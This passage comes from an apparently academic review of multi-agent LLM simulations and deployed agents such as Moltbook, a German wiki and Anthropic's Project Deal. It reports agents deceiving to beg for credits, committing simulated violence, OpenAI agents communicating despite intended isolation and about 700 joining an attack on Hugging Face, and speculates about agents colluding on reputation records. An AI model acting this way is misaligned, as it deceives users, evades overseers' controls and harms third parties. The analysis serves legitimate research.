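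The evidence is better that agents respond to their partners' past choices, as Young's players do. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* compares the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a naming game with two simple learning rules. One picks the letter that partners have recently played most, and the other picks the letter that has earned the agent most per attempt. The first rule described the agents' choices well. But if agents followed it only loosely, a few mistakes might start a gradual shift away from a convention, and the wait could be much shorter than in the example.

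Researchers can sometimes add committed agents, as in the naming game experiments, instead of waiting for rare mistakes to coincide. A convention that survives a large committed minority is unlikely to fall to a few stray choices. This test doesn't detect slow changes in the agents' strategies, which only a longer run can reveal.

### Late collapses and runs that stop too soon

The longest simulations use stored probabilities or fixed strategies to reduce the number of model calls. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) instead ran live agents for 15 days in a simulated town with shops, a police station and a town hall where agents could vote on rules.

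| Study | Length of a run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 10 generations | 5 per model |
| Gupta and colleagues | Up to 50 rounds | 10 per condition |
| *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* | 1,600 meetings | 18 per condition |
| Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | Several per condition, one reported |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | 2,000 generations | 100 per condition |
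| Passaro and colleagues | Up to 100,000 population rounds | 300 or 1,000 per condition |

Each of Akkil and colleagues' towns had ten agents, who had to keep up their energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. In the town run by Grok 4.1 Fast, violence and arson spread quickly and every agent was dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they stopped functioning partway through the run and none survived. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so they must have run out of energy. All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town and the Gemini 3 Flash town. The Claude agents committed no crimes, while the Gemini agents kept committing them until the end of the run.

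Akkil and colleagues think early behaviour could predict later outcomes, because the towns had clearly diverged within the first week. The choice of early signal would matter, since a low crime count did not predict the GPT-5-mini collapse. They also inferred the link between early behaviour and later outcomes from these same runs, so it needs testing on new ones. They say repeated runs gave similar overall outcomes but report figures from only one run per town.

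A norm can also seem to hold because researchers measure only some of the ways to break it. The Claude agents committed no theft, violence or arson, but in 18 cases confirmed from the town's records, an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. This was more than in any other town.

Runs of different lengths are also hard to compare. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in a fifth town with a mixture of models. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. That may be right, but the Grok town lasted only four days and the mixed town ran for 15, so the Grok town's rate covers only the early period. Comparing the first four days of both would remove the difference in length.

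Gupta and colleagues ended the runs in their fishing experiment after 50 rounds, partly to save money and partly because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed by then. A group still fishing in round 50 counts as having survived 50 rounds, however long it would have lasted, so the average survival times are too low for any condition in which some groups reached the limit. The efficiency of DeepSeek-R1 groups stabilised within 15 to 20 rounds and then rose slightly, but 50 rounds are too few to tell whether the improvement would have lasted.

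### Drift, lost variety and failing memory

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates 2,000 generations, long enough to show where selection leads. Its 512 simulated users had either selfish or collectively minded agents, which played three games about shared costs and resources. Depending on the game, 9 to 19 per cent of users still had collectively minded agents at the end when the agents played in groups of 64, compared with 18 to 56 per cent in groups of four.

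These figures are averages over the last 100 generations, so they show where populations ended up but not how long cooperation lasted along the way. Only about 0.5 per cent of users per generation changed their model or attitude at random. At that rate, no such change would occur in 58 per cent of ten-generation runs with a population of twelve. Short experiments would therefore often lack the random changes that let a new type of agent enter the population.

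Studies of long naming games have mostly measured how quickly agents agree. Passaro and colleagues record agreement once more than 98 per cent of recent meetings succeed, but this doesn't show how long the agreement lasts. Their runs are better evidence about failure to agree, because they could continue for up to 100,000 population rounds. When any agent could meet any other, Llama agents were still split between the words in two of the word pairs at that limit, so slow convergence probably doesn't explain the split.

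*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* reports runs of 1,600 meetings, about 200 for each of the 16 agents, which may be too short to show whether groups eventually agree. Groups on centralised networks settled into fragments with different conventions. The researchers chose this length because earlier naming games on similar networks had finished well before it. But those games used simple programmed agents, and language models may take longer to overcome local agreement. Continuing a few fragmented runs for ten times as long would show whether the fragments last.

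Some conventions may be only marginally stable, meaning that a small deviation from them neither grows nor dies out at first. Researchers who watch only a short run could easily mistake such a convention for a lasting one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, calculations showed that agreement on the favoured word was only marginally stable when QwQ agents chose between "husband" and "wife".

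Populations can also lose variety long before any problem is visible. If twelve agents in each generation copy the strategies of randomly chosen predecessors unchanged, the chance that two agents have different strategies falls by a twelfth each generation. When all twelve strategies differ at the start, this chance is 46 per cent in the tenth generation and 0.02 per cent in the hundredth. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* calls such change through chance copying memetic drift. Rewriting adds new strategies, but if the model keeps producing similar ones, selection has little variety to act on when free riders appear or the rules change.

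Agents that run for a long time face a further problem with memory. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* describes three stages:

- Early on, the prompt still holds the agent's instructions and history, and its behaviour varies mainly through chance.
- Once the history no longer fits in the prompt, the program has to search for relevant passages. The agent may then reinterpret earlier commitments or drift away from its assigned personality.
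- Later, the agent summarises its own summaries, including claims that were never true, and its behaviour can collapse into a fixed pattern.

The review proposes measuring how many rounds pass before an agent's fidelity to its personality falls by half. The Donor Game and the naming game can't show this decay, because their agents see only a few recent events. An agent that must remember for months which partners kept their promises might start to punish the wrong ones, and cooperation could fail even if the agent's strategy never changed.

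### How long a generation lasts

A generation boundary can represent a model release, a prompt edit or a user's switch to another agent, and these events happen at very different rates. Cooperation that lasts ten generations on average would last about ten days if a developer replaces poor prompts every day, but about 40 months if each generation is a model release and releases come every four months.

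*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* defines a generation more precisely, as one opportunity for each user to copy a random peer. On average, half the users do so, because under the imitation rule the chance that one user copies another and the chance of the reverse add up to one. Each user therefore copies a peer about 1,000 times in 2,000 generations. If real users did this once a week, the simulation would cover about 19 years, or 83 years if they did it once a month. The paper says its results describe where selection leads, not how soon any deployment would get there. It also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would slow the process.

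Running a simulation in real time doesn't solve the problem. A day in Akkil and colleagues' towns lasted as long as a real day, but the designers decided how quickly agents lost energy and what they had to do to regain it. The Grok agents' collapse within four days is therefore no reason to expect a group of Grok agents in a workplace to fail that quickly.

Which events matter depends on the cause of the failure. The number of rewrites matters if a model makes strategies stingier whenever it rewrites them, while the number of encounters matters if conventions change through mistakes. If each agent had one encounter per second, the ten agents in the earlier example would take an average of 16 minutes to leave convention B, and the 40 agents would take nearly eight years. With one encounter per day, the ten agents would take almost three years.

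A simulation also fixes the number of encounters agents have between replacements. Donor Game agents have 24, while a deployed agent might have thousands between two edits of its prompt. Ten generations in deployment would then include as many rewrites as the experiment but many more chances for mistakes, so no single factor could convert simulated time into calendar time. Researchers could test how much this matters by running ten generations again but increasing the encounters in each from 24 to 240.

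## What has been observed among deployed agents

In 2026, language-model agents began to leave public records of how they behave together outside experiments. They have written more than a million posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January. In May and June, thousands of OpenAI's agents found that they could edit a small German wiki and used it to send messages to one another. Another group of OpenAI's agents worked together during a security test in July. Anthropic has also had agents trade real goods on behalf of its employees.

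Only the agents on Moltbook and in Anthropic's market acted for users, since OpenAI was testing the others. But no experimenter had chosen those agents' partners or told them to cooperate, so their behaviour is still useful for comparison with the simulations.

### Variation, transmission and selection in practice

Vallinder and Hughes argued that deployed agents differ, pass on behaviour and survive according to their success. There is good evidence that they differ. Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as assistants and coding agents that visit the site alongside their main tasks. According to *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), the agents use models from several developers, and each has its own files for personality, goals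 and memories.

An owner's prompt can determine whether an agent takes part in cultural evolution. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed agents with different personalities, models and safety rules on Moltbook. One prompt tells the agent to do nothing when in doubt and never to follow instructions in other agents' posts. An agent that obeyed it would write little for others to copy and copy little itself.

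However, different prompts do not always produce different behaviour. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts written by about 120,000 agents between 27 January and 9 March. It found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile.

Behaviour can pass between agents in several ways. Moltbook has its agents download a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and follow it, so a single edit can reach the whole population. Agents also read one another's posts. Behaviour could also spread more slowly if developers trained new models on text that agents had written. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) studied the effects of such training by comparing models trained on Moltbook posts with models trained on an equal amount of human text, but this does not show that any developer trains models on agents'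 text. Many deployed models, however, have little contact with one another. Lee and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots serve billions of people without influencing each other.

The evidence for selection is the weakest. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of agents had stopped posting more than two days before the end of their study, but many owners may have lost interest. For this to count as selection, less successful agents would have to leave sooner, and newcomers would have to inherit something from those that stayed. An agent's karma, the site's measure of approval, was almost uncorrelated with its activity (0.05), and new agents start with the site's instructions and their owner's prompt. None of the studies discussed here documents how users or companies decide which agents to keep, replace or copy.

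| Step | Documented | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Agents have different models, prompts and memories | How common each model and type of prompt is |
| Transmission through instructions | Agents download the same files, and activity shifts when the files change | Owners copy the prompts of successful agents |
| Transmission between agents | Agents use names and wording that they can see | Generous or selfish strategies spread in the same way |
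| Transmission through training | Researchers have trained models on Moltbook posts | Commercial models acquire habits from other agents' posts |
| Selection | Most Moltbook agents stop posting within weeks | Users and companies replace agents because they perform badly |

### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook can show how agents influence one another only if agents, not people, decided what to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated human influence from how regularly each author posted, because an agent checks the site on a schedule but a person can tell it to post at any time. For each of 9,838 authors with at least five posts over 14 days, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. Li classified authors with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent) and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced (54.8 per cent). The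 remaining 29.9 per cent were unclear.

The share of autonomous agents is probably too low, because the schedule determines when an agent checks the site but not whether it posts. If an agent posts after a randomly chosen share p of its checks, Li's measure comes to

√(1 − p)

An agent would have to post after more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in early February. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score just over 1 and count as human-influenced.

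Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that agents with irregular rhythms had more attentive owners, but not that the owners told them what to write. Promotional language and the characteristics of owners' accounts, which might also indicate human influence, were not significantly associated with posting rhythm.

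Other estimates differ widely. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates that people steered 15 to 20 per cent of active posters to some degree, based on posting patterns and what profiles disclosed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with no human users. De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, accept that nobody can fully verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that there were too many posts for people to have kept intervening. The volume makes it unlikely that people wrote most of the comments, but they could still have chosen the topics.

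The number of people behind the agents is disputed. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X, almost all with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71.1 per cent of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and one person could have created many of them. The two counts cover different dates and sets of agents, so both may be correct. Li also found that four accounts together produced 32 per cent of all comments.

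*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners' files set the beliefs, personality and posting rules of agents on Moltbook. Agents at work have such prompts too, so this kind of human influence does not make Moltbook a worse guide to deployed agents. Posts that people write or order directly are weaker evidence of how agents behave, and they may include the most famous ones. Li examined six themes that spread widely, among them claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and could trace none of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

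### Shared habits and shared instructions

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for norms in the 189 Moltbook communities with at least 100 posts between 27 January and 28 February. A program grouped each community's posts by similarity, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one norm in 130 communities.

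The researchers checked the judge on posts that create units of a digital token. These posts have a fixed format that a simple program can recognise. The judge's descriptions matched the program's results almost perfectly, but this was an easy test. The ten posts closest to the centre of a group are bound to be similar, so the procedure might find norms where none exist. Running it on artificial communities of randomly chosen posts would show how often this happens.

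Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that 92.5 per cent of the 863 communities with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic in similar proportions. Both findings may be right, because a community's posts can share a format without sharing a subject.

Agents can also acquire the same habit without learning it from one another. On Moltbook, 63.4 per cent of all posts were in a single community, "general", which was the only one used in the code examples in the platform's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute its dominance, which resembles the outcome of a naming game, to these examples and to token-creating agents that used it as a dumping ground. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters in their convention experiment to prevent this kind of influence.

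Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to compare activity before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of actions in that period fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After a redesign of the checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

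These effects resemble those in Ye and colleagues' prompt experiments, where small changes to the instructions greatly altered behaviour. But a limit enforced by the server would reduce activity however agents interpreted it. The comparisons also have no control group, because all the agents received the new instructions at about the same time. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced puzzles that agents had to solve before posting and relaxed its rules about following other agents. Posts rose by 160 per cent, but the data cannot show how much each change contributed.

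### Complaints, punishment and rewards

On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 token-creating posts, 96 per cent of that day's posts in Feng and colleagues' data. In communities devoted to other subjects, the researchers found 886 posts that discussed the flood of token posts in ordinary language, and classified 305 of them as complaints. Complaints came from 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the flood and from 30 of the 60 unaffected communities that did.

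This shows that agents object to spam. Feng and colleagues take it as evidence that agents enforce norms, but it doesn't show that the objections changed anyone's behaviour. Agents could sanction each other with downvotes but rarely did. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had received one. Claude agents in the Donor Game also rarely punished others, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because agents on Moltbook mostly followed their checklist.

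An instruction had a clearer effect than the complaints. On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in "general", and such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 per day. Total posting also fell, so the share of these posts dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studied how agents react to a more serious problem, posts that urge other agents to take some action. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that about 18 per cent of the 39,026 posts in the study contained such language but that toxic replies were rare, which Manik and Wang interpreted as a sign of self-regulation. Toxic replies may instead be rare because developers train the agents' models to be polite. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to see how the same agents respond to such posts before reading any other replies.

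Upvotes could in principle act as selection by rewarding some posts over others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Feng and colleagues examined 45,275 agents and found that the more popular ones in particular wrote most of their posts after their most upvoted post. They interpret this as a response to the reward.

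Falling engagement might explain the same pattern. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comments fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent after 5 February, when agents began checking the site more often. If upvotes became scarcer too, an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one, so most of its posts would come later even if upvotes had no influence. A better test would compare agents whose similar posts happened to receive different numbers of upvotes.

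### Copying on a German wiki

The best evidence that agents copy one another comes from the wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 13,661 edits made under 3,099 self-chosen names from 24 May to 22 June. Their main results concern the 1,201 names used to edit pages about test questions. The agents were taking a timed test with several rounds, and those that were ahead left questions and answers for those behind. No agent remembered anything after its run, so information could reach later agents only through the wiki. For each edit, the researchers could reconstruct which pages and recent changes the agent could have seen.

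Agents tended to choose each option about as often as it appeared in front of them. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits had about a one in five chance of being chosen next. When two in ten recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. De Marzo and colleagues also studied 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round. They describe the chance that an agent writes form A as

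P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance of the reverse.

Perez and colleagues used the same kind of straight line to describe the telephone game, so this rule also has an attractor, at μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B). If each group of newcomers reads only what the previous group wrote, the distance from the attractor shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ_A − μ_B with each group. The last column of the table applies this to the average values De Marzo and colleagues found.

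| Kind of wording | μ_A + μ_B | Initial distance left after ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Terms invented on the wiki | 0.09 | 39% |
| Near-synonyms | 0.23 | 7% |
| Capitals, number formats and similar habits | 0.28 | 4% |

An early writer could therefore influence an invented term for a long time, but capitalisation would soon return to the model's usual style. De Marzo and colleagues warn that outsiders could steer such a population by writing first. This follows from their model, but they did not test it with planted text.

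The evidence that agents copy each other is weaker for their choice of page than for their choice of words. Agents with the same task started at about the same time, so if a fifth of recent edits concerned one task, perhaps a fifth of newcomers had that task too and chose its page for that reason. But the task gives an agent no reason to prefer "R4" to "#4". When a page favoured one form and recent edits on other pages favoured another, agents used the page's form in 72 per cent of 348 cases.

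Laboratory experiments had already shown that language-model agents can form conventions, and the wiki supports that general finding, though the details fit less well. In most naming games where any agent could meet any other, the whole group agreed on one word, whereas agents on different wiki pages developed different habits. Proportional copying also doesn't strengthen a majority. If 60 per cent of the uses on a page had the same invented form, about 59 per cent of newcomers would use it, assuming μ_A and μ_B were equal. Agents on the wiki had no reward for matching, which may explain the difference.

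De Marzo and colleagues fitted their models to the wiki after the event, so the results describe what happened rather than forecast it. In their page model, 8.4 per cent of pages attract at least ten names, close to the actual 9.7 per cent. The record cannot be used to test for collective bias, because that would require knowing what the same agents write when they work alone.

### Helping strangers

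Agents on the wiki had little prospect of the later rewards that make generosity worthwhile in the Donor Game. Anyone could use any name, and half the names were active for no more than about two hours. Agents still left answers for others, but this took only an edit, while a donor in the game may give up half of what it has. An agent that found a page of answers may also have added its own just because it was imitating what was there.

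The wiki therefore shows that agents can help strangers without any apparent reward for a good reputation, at least when helping takes almost no effort. It provides little evidence about whether agents would keep helping if they had to give up something significant. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that investigators could not determine whether the tests were part of the models' training. If they were, successful behaviour could also have changed the models' weights, which stay fixed in the simulations.

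In July, agents cooperated on a larger scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

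Neither the Donor Game nor the naming game could have predicted this, because both give agents partners and a way to interact, which the July agents found for themselves. They also had similar aims, so working together was less of a sacrifice than giving away resources in the Donor Game. The figures do not measure how often deployed agents would behave this way, since all 1,200 were taking a hacking test and had already found a way to communicate.

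Simon compares both incidents with the way people organise themselves when a disaster cuts off their usual means of communication. Simon, working from published investigations, notes that some agents refused to join in or challenged the others, and that several invented the same conventions independently. Similar models, training, instructions or surroundings could lead agents to the same convention separately, so a convention shared by hundreds of agents does not prove cultural transmission.

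### Agents that trade for people

The closest thing to a controlled experiment with deployed agents is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office. Claude agents bought and sold items such as a snowboard and a folding bicycle on behalf of 69 people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* describes four parallel versions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, while the other two used a random mix of Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants actually exchanged the items in only one version, and they did not know which one until the end.

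Models were assigned at random, so differences in the mixed markets can be attributed to the model. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports Anthropic's finding that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The agents' 186 deals were worth a little over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the stronger model gained roughly a tenth of the price. Anthropic had asked beforehand whether stronger models would have an advantage, but that question was not a forecast from a simulation.

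Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. This matters for selection because users who can't tell that an agent performs badly have no reason to replace it. In the Donor Game, by contrast, selection follows the scores exactly. If users based only a fifth of their replacements on performance and made the rest for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour, the selection term in the Price equation would be a fifth as large, while a rewriting bias would still affect every rewritten prompt.

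Companies may measure performance better than individuals do, especially if they run thousands of agents on the same task, so their selection of agents might come close to the strict selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. Project Deal cannot show whether it does, because the project lasted only a week and Anthropic chose all the models. Forty-six per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service, but participants did not choose between competing agents or replace any.

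### Resemblance after the fact

None of the studies discussed here made a forecast from a simulation and then checked it against deployed agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* reports that patterns on Moltbook match the findings of controlled studies in which agents conform to a majority. The researchers noticed the match afterwards, when they could choose from many patterns on the site and many laboratory results.

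Even with a forecast of how agents on Moltbook would behave, the outcome would be hard to interpret because the agents' prompts are hidden and most of their models are unknown. Only 1.5 per cent of the Moltbook agents with profiles name their model. Of these, 89 per cent name Claude, but they may not be typical. If a simulation with Claude agents failed to match the site, the cause could be the interaction rules, the mix of models or the owners' prompts.

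Researchers also lack a comparison group. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) calls its lack of data from a human platform its most important gap in external validity. Such data would show whether a pattern is specific to agents. To show that interaction caused the pattern, researchers would also need agents with the same models and prompts that could not read one another's posts. Having many studies of Moltbook doesn't make up for this, because they cover the same site over the same few weeks.

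Which incidents researchers can study depends on chance and secrecy. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Within hours, an independent researcher was sharing other sites where agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had found them by having his own agent search for traces like those on the wiki. Such a search would miss agents that leave different traces or communicate only inside a company.

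The newly found sites could still provide a first test. De Marzo and colleagues could keep the values they estimated from the wiki, publish a forecast of how often agents elsewhere copy visible names and wording, and only then examine the records. A laboratory group could make a competing forecast by having agents that run on the same models edit artificial wiki pages. Neither forecast could use data from the test sites, and both groups would need to decide in advance how large an error would count as failure.

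## Which inferences from simulation to deployment hold

Since nobody has yet checked a forecast from these simulations against deployed agents, anyone who applies a result to deployment has to rely on an argument. Consider the claim that a model whose copies cooperate in the Donor Game will make deployed agents cooperate. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Copies of the model cooperate in the simulation.
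2. A particular mechanism, such as selection among agents that track reputations, produces this cooperation.
3. The same mechanism operates among deployed agents.
4. Nothing else in deployment cancels its effect.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41 per cent. The chance that deployed agents will cooperate could be higher, because they might do so for reasons unrelated to the game.

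### From the effect to its cause

Guala (2003) argues in *Experimental Localism and External Validity* that it makes little sense to ask about external validity before one is confident of what caused the effect in the experiment itself.

The Donor Game experiment supports the first premise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one prompt. But it doesn't identify which of several possible causes produced the result, and the conditions deployment would have to meet for the result to hold there depend on the cause.

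| Possible cause in the game | What deployment would need |
|---|---|
| The model is generous from the start | Tasks and prompts that bring out the same generosity |
| The model makes strategies more generous when it rewrites them | Agents whose instructions the model keeps rewriting |
| Selection favours generous agents | Partners that reward generosity, and users who replace agents that do badly |

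A company that writes its agents' prompts by hand and never lets a model revise them could meet the first condition but not the second. Researchers can't know what to look for in deployment until they know which cause was responsible.

Researchers also need to say which deployment they mean. Guala illustrates this with preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Some economists doubted that the reversals would survive in real markets, so experimenters let people repeat their choices, trade, and deal with arbitrageurs, who profit from other people's inconsistent prices. Repetition and arbitrage together nearly eliminated the reversals. But Guala points out that this result applies only to markets with those features, and many people buy a house only once or twice in their lives.

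Deployed agents interact in many different situations. An agent that sells a used bicycle may never meet the buyer's agent again, while two companies' purchasing agents may deal with each other every day and can return favours directly. The Donor Game models a third situation, in which agents deal with near-strangers but know something of their past behaviour.

### When the same action means something else

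A mechanism can be present in deployment but have nothing to act on. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes the claim that a policy works somewhere from the claims that it works in general and that it will work for us. Her main example is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food for children. Malnutrition fell significantly there. A programme modelled on it in Bangladesh had little success, and after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas it covered as elsewhere.

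Cartwright attributes the difference between India and Bangladesh to how households managed food, not to how children responded to it. Bangladeshi families often gave the child the programme's food in place of its usual share, which went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of the women's tasks, so the programme had educated people who didn't make the decisions. The same principle could hold in both countries, that children do better when well-informed people who control the food give them more of it, but only in India did mothers control the food and the project's supplies add to what children ate.

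A donation in the Donor Game may have the same problem. The agent gives away units that belong to it, whereas a deployed agent usually handles its user's money, time or data. Giving some of that to a stranger's agent could be generous to the other agent but negligent towards the user, and a model trained to serve its user might refuse. Researchers could test this by rerunning the game with one extra sentence saying that the units belong to a client.

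Even when an action does mean the same thing, its effect depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the conditions without which a cause can't act. She writes the outcome for a unit u as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

where X is the cause under study, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is the unit's baseline. All the support factors are in b. Let u be a population of agents, Y the share of resources they donate, and X the choice between two models. Then b depends on the prompt, on what agents know about their partners, and on who those partners are. An experiment estimates the average of b for its own mixture of conditions. In the Donor Game, that means one main prompt, records that are visible from the second round, and partners that all run on the same model. The average would carry over if every combination of conditions were as common in deployment, but Cartwright expects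 such a match to be rare.

### Adjusting for known differences

If the conditions are merely more or less common in deployment, researchers can correct for that. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If age is the only relevant difference, one can predict the effect there by weighting each group's result by its share of New York's population:

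P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York.

For agents, z could be whether an agent can see its partner's record. Suppose agents on some model help in 80 per cent of encounters when they can see the record and in 30 per cent when they can't. If they can see it in 10 per cent of encounters in deployment, the formula gives a helping rate of 35 per cent. Researchers who had only run the experiment with the record visible would have expected 80 per cent. To make the correction, they have to run it without the record too, and find out how often deployed agents can see one.

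The formula can fail if z is only a proxy for the factor that matters. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and people with the same skills may differ in age between the two cities. Prompt layout could cause the same problem if companies that write prompts as lists also tend to add strict rules against sharing. Weighting laboratory results by the share of companies that use lists would then give the wrong answer, because the laboratory's lists contained no such rules.

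Pearl and Bareinboim record these assumptions in selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with an extra arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The researcher assumes that variables without an extra arrow work the same way in both. If every variable has one, the researcher can infer nothing about the target from the experiment. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a criterion for deciding, from any such diagram, whether the similarities are enough to transfer the results.

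This part of the inference is easier for deployed agents than for people. A model with the same weights and settings that receives exactly the same text will give each possible reply with the same probability, at work or in a laboratory, so that part of the diagram needs no extra arrow. But the same text almost never occurs in both places. A donor in the game reads a few lines of rules, while a working agent may have read hundreds of emails. Researchers therefore have to describe the text by a few features, such as whether it includes the partner's record, and assume that the rest makes no difference. Ye and colleagues' experiments with prompt layout show that this assumption can fail badly.

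### How to compare agents without already knowing the answer

All these methods require knowledge of the deployment, which creates a problem that Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* describes as a circle (Trott reviews the book at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*). To know that a model system is a good guide to its target, researchers have to know that the same causes are at work in both, but if they knew how the causes worked in the target, they wouldn't need the model system. For example, if researchers had to establish that selection makes deployed agents cooperate before they could trust the Donor Game, the game would be redundant.

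*Models and mechanisms* proposed Steel's method, comparative process tracing, to justify extrapolation despite relevant differences between the model system and the target and limited knowledge of the target. The method compares the two only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically test it on people. They found that all three species process aflatoxin similarly at first, but that mice then make it harmless far more effectively than rats or humans do. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without following the whole process in people.

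The explanation of cooperation by selection also has stages that researchers can compare separately:

- Agents learn how their partners have treated others.
- They give more to partners that have been generous.
- Generous agents therefore get better results.
- Users or companies keep the agents with better results.
- New agents take over the instructions of those that stayed.

The comparison should start with how users and companies decide which agents to keep, because there is very little evidence that they choose by performance. If a company's records show that they don't, this explanation fails for that company, even if the other stages match well. Its agents might still cooperate because the model is generous from the start.

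Testing whether agents favour generous partners is easier than testing any stage of human cancer. Cancer researchers studied aflatoxin's effects on human cells outside the body, whereas researchers studying agents could, with a company's permission, copy an entire deployed agent, including its real prompt and memory, and offer it partners with good and bad records. This would avoid much of the circularity, because they could test the agent's responses without waiting to see whether the deployed population cooperates. The method works less well for forecasts about deployments that don't exist yet, since there are no records of how agents are replaced.

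### Making deployment more like the experiment

Another solution is to make the target more like the experiment. Guala (2005), in *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, discusses the sociologist Bruno Latour's view that Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked in a test on a French farm in 1881 because Pasteur had turned the farm into a laboratory. Guala rejects Latour's conclusion that experimental results never apply outside laboratories, but agrees that reshaping the world to match the experiment is perhaps the safest way to make a result carry over. He writes that applied science usually succeeds "as much by construction as by accurate representation". Economists took this approach with auctions for mobile phone licences, which they tested in a laboratory at Caltech before governments used them.

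The operator of a marketplace for agents could similarly show each agent a verified record of its partner's past behaviour, as the Donor Game does, and replace agents by a published rule. Cartwright would advise aiming for the conditions under which the cause works best, instead of copying the experiment's average mixture. The operator's greater control over what agents can see and do would also make it less likely that something else cancels the effect. But that control has limits, because agents that can exchange messages elsewhere could agree to give each other good records, and OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate that nobody had intended.

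### The evidence each kind of claim needs

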